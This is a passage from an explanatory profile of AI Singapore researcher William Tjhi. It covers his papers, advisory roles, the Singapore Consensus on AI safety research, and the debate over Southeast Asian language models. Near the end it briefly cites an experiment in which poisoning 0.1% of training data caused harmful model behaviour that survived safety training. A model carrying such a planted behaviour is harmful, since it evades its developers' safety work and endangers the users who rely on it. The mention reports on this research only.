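The pattern fits a research head who is closest to the work on testing. Teo is listed last on the version 3 paper, which also fits Teo's senior position in the project. But teams apply these conventions differently. The number of authors also changed between versions, from 31 in the earlier preprint to 30 in the version that Ng and colleagues published in December 2025.

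The list for version 4.8 is even weaker evidence of what Tjhi did. It includes Pereira, whose job is partnerships, so it probably covers the whole team and not just the people who trained or tested the models. Tjhi's name on it shows only that he was involved in 2026.

BHASA is much more informative because it lists what each author contributed. Leong led the project, wrote the code for testing the models and designed the language-processing tests. Ngui and Susanto managed and designed LINDSEA and the cultural tests, and Rengarajan was responsible for the Tamil versions. Tjhi "set the direction for the project", gave general advice and reviewed the manuscript.

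He also did some of the detailed work. He helped check Indonesian questions about what pronouns refer to and what sentences imply, and helped judge the models' Indonesian translations and summaries. So he must read Indonesian well, though none of his profiles mention it. The SEA-HELM paper lists four core contributors, and he is not among them. This suggests that his part there was again mostly direction and advice, though the paper does not state this.

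## What else does he do, and what has he said in public?

Besides his job at AI Singapore, Tjhi is an adviser to the Indonesia AI Institute, a technical adviser to the ASEAN Applied Research Centre, and a part-time machine-learning consultant to a start-up, according to his NUS Executive Education profile. The profile is undated, so it's unclear whether he still holds any of these roles.

### Outside roles

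The only dated evidence for any of the three roles is from 2024, when Tjhi sat on a panel at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society for research on language processing. His biography in ACL's *Challenges and Opportunities with SEA LLMs* (2024) lists the ASEAN Applied Research Centre and the start-up, but not the Indonesia AI Institute. No source consulted confirms any of them after that year.

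NUS Executive Education mentions guidance to governments and companies on AI training and development, but it is unclear from the wording whether the Indonesia AI Institute as a whole provides this or whether it is Tjhi's own task there. The ASEAN Applied Research Centre is named after the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and presumably does applied research for the region. The sources consulted don't describe its work or show whether it is an official ASEAN body.

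NUS Executive Education calls the start-up a "stealth" company, meaning one that has not yet made its product public, and says a co-founder of Traveloka founded it. ACL gives its name as Sembly. StartupIntros' *Derianto Kusuma* lists Kusuma as Sembly's founder, and Traveloka (2018) confirms that he co-founded the travel company and resigned as its technology chief in November 2018. Kusuma is therefore very probably the founder NUS means. StartupIntros says Sembly makes an AI meeting assistant, but may have confused it with another firm of the same name.

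According to the ACL biography, Tjhi spent "a few years" with A*STAR, IHPC's parent agency, worked on GovTech's first data science efforts, and led language processing at Traveloka for a time. He then became one of AI Singapore's first engineers and helped set up 100 Experiments and the apprenticeship programme. AI Singapore had publicly described 100 Experiments by December 2017, so he probably joined that year or soon after, well before his first language-model papers. In his spare time he contributed to the volunteer communities Data Science SG and Data Science Indonesia.

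### The Singapore Conference on AI

On 26 April 2025, Tjhi took part in the Singapore Conference on AI, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed research on AI safety. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists Tjhi among its many contributors, along with Yifan Mai, the Stanford co-author of SEA-HELM.

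An eight-member planning committee, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote a first draft based on existing research agendas. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times to bring out points of broad agreement. The text covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and leaves out policy.

The report recommends work in three areas:

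- **Risk assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It needs better tests of dangerous abilities, more precise measurement, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly, and verifying the result.
- **Control** covers monitoring systems after release, intervening when they go wrong, and helping society adapt.

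Song and colleagues also encourage competitors to share safety research that gives nobody much of an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

The passage on benchmarks is the closest to Tjhi's own work. According to it, benchmarks miss much of the real world's complexity, and simple choices in experimental design can greatly change how a model's values appear. The report doesn't record who suggested what. Contributors took part in their individual capacities, and a person can comment on a draft without agreeing with all of it, so Tjhi's name on the list doesn't show his position on any of the recommendations.

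Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the report after a second meeting in May 2026. The new contributor list includes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore but not Tjhi. The update adds a separate fourth area for societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that can act as well as answer. One principle is to give an agent no more access than it needs. The update also focuses more on openly released models, because people can remove their safeguards and use them without oversight. That concern also applies to SEA-LION, which anyone can download.

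### Interviews and talks

Few of Tjhi's public statements are available in writing. The fullest source is a conversation with Potsawee Manakul, a senior AI researcher at SCB 10X. The Thai company works with AI Singapore on SEA-LION. SCB 10X's *Building Multilingual LLM for Southeast Asia* (2025) summarises the conversation without separating the two speakers' views, so the views below come from the conversation as a whole, and Tjhi may not have put them this way himself.

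The two researchers discussed the mistakes global models make about the region. Image generators get local clothing and food wrong, and chatbots give incorrect information about businesses in smaller cities. Replies can also be fluent but sound rude to local people. According to the summary, the cause is training data that is "nearly 95%" English, but this figure may be a garbled version of a statistic about the share of models, not the share of English in their training data. The Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) cites data collected by AI Singapore showing that 95% of models train mainly on English, or on English combined with Arabic, Chinese or Japanese.

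People at AI Singapore have long made the same basic complaint. *AI can help bridge Southeast Asia’s 1,000 languages* (Austin, 2024) quotes Teo as saying that the region "is not well represented in the digital space".

Mixed speech was another difficulty. Singlish combines English with Chinese languages, Malay and others, while Taglish combines Tagalog and English. The mixing can happen inside a single word. In "nag-drive ako" ("I drove"), a Tagalog prefix marks the tense of an English verb. A model that has learned the two languages from separate texts may have seen few such forms. Training data is also hard to find, since people use Singlish mostly in conversation and on social media. The Carnegie Endowment notes that speakers switch between Singlish and standard English, which makes the two hard to separate, and that data from informal sources may have an anti-establishment slant. There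 has been some progress. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* lists Singlish and mixed-language input among the abilities of MERaLiON, SEA-LION's sister model.

The summary calls AI Singapore's test suite "Seahound", almost certainly a mishearing of SEA-HELM. Its claim that no standard tests exist for the region's languages is too strong, because *OpenSeal* used established reasoning tests that include Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Tamil. Tjhi certainly knew of such tests, because the BHASA team had found errors in one.

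The plans for 2025 and 2026 included more partnerships and applications in health, education and public services. Priorities included safety, such as resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and smaller models that cost less to run. Mark Pereira has described similar work on models that run on local devices, according to GovInsider. Another aim was for models to understand images, for example to recognise historic sites and local dishes or filter out culturally offensive pictures.

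The conversation ended with a case for cooperation, in which global models would provide reasoning and coding and regional models would provide cultural knowledge. SEA-LION already works partly this way, because its recent versions are built on global models.

Tjhi's biographies come closer to a personal view. At Traveloka, he saw how hard it was to process Indonesian, which then had few datasets and tools. According to ACL's biography, this inspired the Southeast Asian language programme he later started at AI Singapore. SCAI describes him as "intrigued" by the difficulty of turning research into something useful in the "messy world of the industry". Speakers often write their own biographies, though neither page states that he did.

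There is no record of what Tjhi said in at least two other talks. One was the 2024 ACL panel, which also included Sarana Nutanong, a Thai researcher, and Ayu Purwarianti of the Bandung Institute of Technology. Each panellist had six to eight minutes, and one of the set topics was whether regional models are necessary. The other was at a conference in Indonesia, for which Sanata Dharma University's *Keynote Speakers* page lists him. The page has no date, but another speaker's biography mentions a doctorate completed in March 2024, so the conference was after that.

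### Are regional models still needed?

The need for a regional model was clearer in early 2024. Reuters' *Singapore builds AI model to ‘represent’ Southeast Asians* (2024) reported that people who tried Llama 2 or Mistral in Indonesian or Thai usually got gibberish in English. Global models have improved a great deal since then. The NVIDIA model that SEA-LION 4.8 is based on already handled Indonesian almost as well as the adapted version, so someone who just wants a chatbot in Indonesian may not need a regional model.

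The much larger gains in other languages, especially Tamil and Burmese, are the best recent evidence for regional work, but they show only how much adaptation helped one open model. The NVIDIA model was so weak in those two languages that another global model might have beaten the adapted version without extra training. The sources consulted have no scores comparing SEA-LION 4.8 with the leading commercial models of late 2026, so they don't establish whether it is the better choice in any language. That comparison requires good local tests, which is a reason to keep funding SEA-HELM even if global models turn out to be ahead.

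In early 2026, the *OpenSeal* researchers at NUS adapted an English-only model with 7 billion parameters for under US$12,000 in computing. They trained it on English sentences paired with translations, and it matched or beat regional models of similar size on translation and commonsense reasoning. This makes cost a weaker objection to regional models than it once was, but it also raises the question of how much a large public programme adds.

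However, in a trial with a smaller model, training on sentence pairs instead of ordinary text mostly improved translation. The score for translating out of English rose from 12.51 to 24.12, while the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose only from 43.28 to 44.09. The researchers did not test manners or local knowledge.

A regional model is supposed to add those things, but they are hard to get from text alone. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of *kedaulatan*, the Malay word for sovereignty. Its root refers to the mystical authority of a ruler, while the English word suggests control over a bounded territory. A model could translate the word correctly and still apply the English idea, especially if it was trained mostly on English text.

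Building on foreign models also creates dependence. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION from scratch partly to avoid copyrighted text, which it cannot do with a base model that another company has already trained. *OpenSeal* adds that no earlier Southeast Asian model fully discloses its training data, including the data behind its base model. It cites an experiment in which tampering with 0.1% of the data caused harmful behaviour that could survive later safety training. This is a serious concern for government users, though it applies to most global models too.

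*Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) described SEA-LION in July as replacing Llama with Qwen. Version 4.8 has since moved to NVIDIA, so AI Singapore still needs a supplier but can evidently change which one it uses.

The Carnegie Endowment sees a benefit in building a model regardless of its test scores, because engineers and officials who have done so are better placed to negotiate with foreign providers and make specific demands of them. But it also asks whether the money would be better spent on people than on computers, since many Southeast Asians are not fluent in their own communities' languages. Developers showed modest interest in SEA-LION. In December 2024, it had 282 stars, which work much like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with about 27,500 for Llama 3. This comparison is a poor measure of use because Llama has a worldwide audience.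 More recently, Marketing-Interactive's *Votee AI and AI Singapore team up to develop AI models* reported that a Hong Kong company had agreed to explore new models for the region with AI Singapore, which shows some commercial interest but not yet a product.

It is also unclear how well a Singaporean model can represent Southeast Asia. The Jakarta Post opinion piece *An LLM for ASEAN by ASEAN* (2025) called SEA-LION a significant step but objected that its funding and technical development were too centralised for a truly collaborative model. The region has more than 1,200 languages, and the Gemma-based version 4 of SEA-LION received further training in only nine of them. Sailor 2, a rival regional model, was also trained on Javanese, Sundanese and Cebuano. In a 2023 experiment cited by the Carnegie Endowment, ChatGPT translated none of 30 English sentences correctly into Sundanese. Current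 models would probably do better, but a regional model has the most room to help with smaller languages like this.
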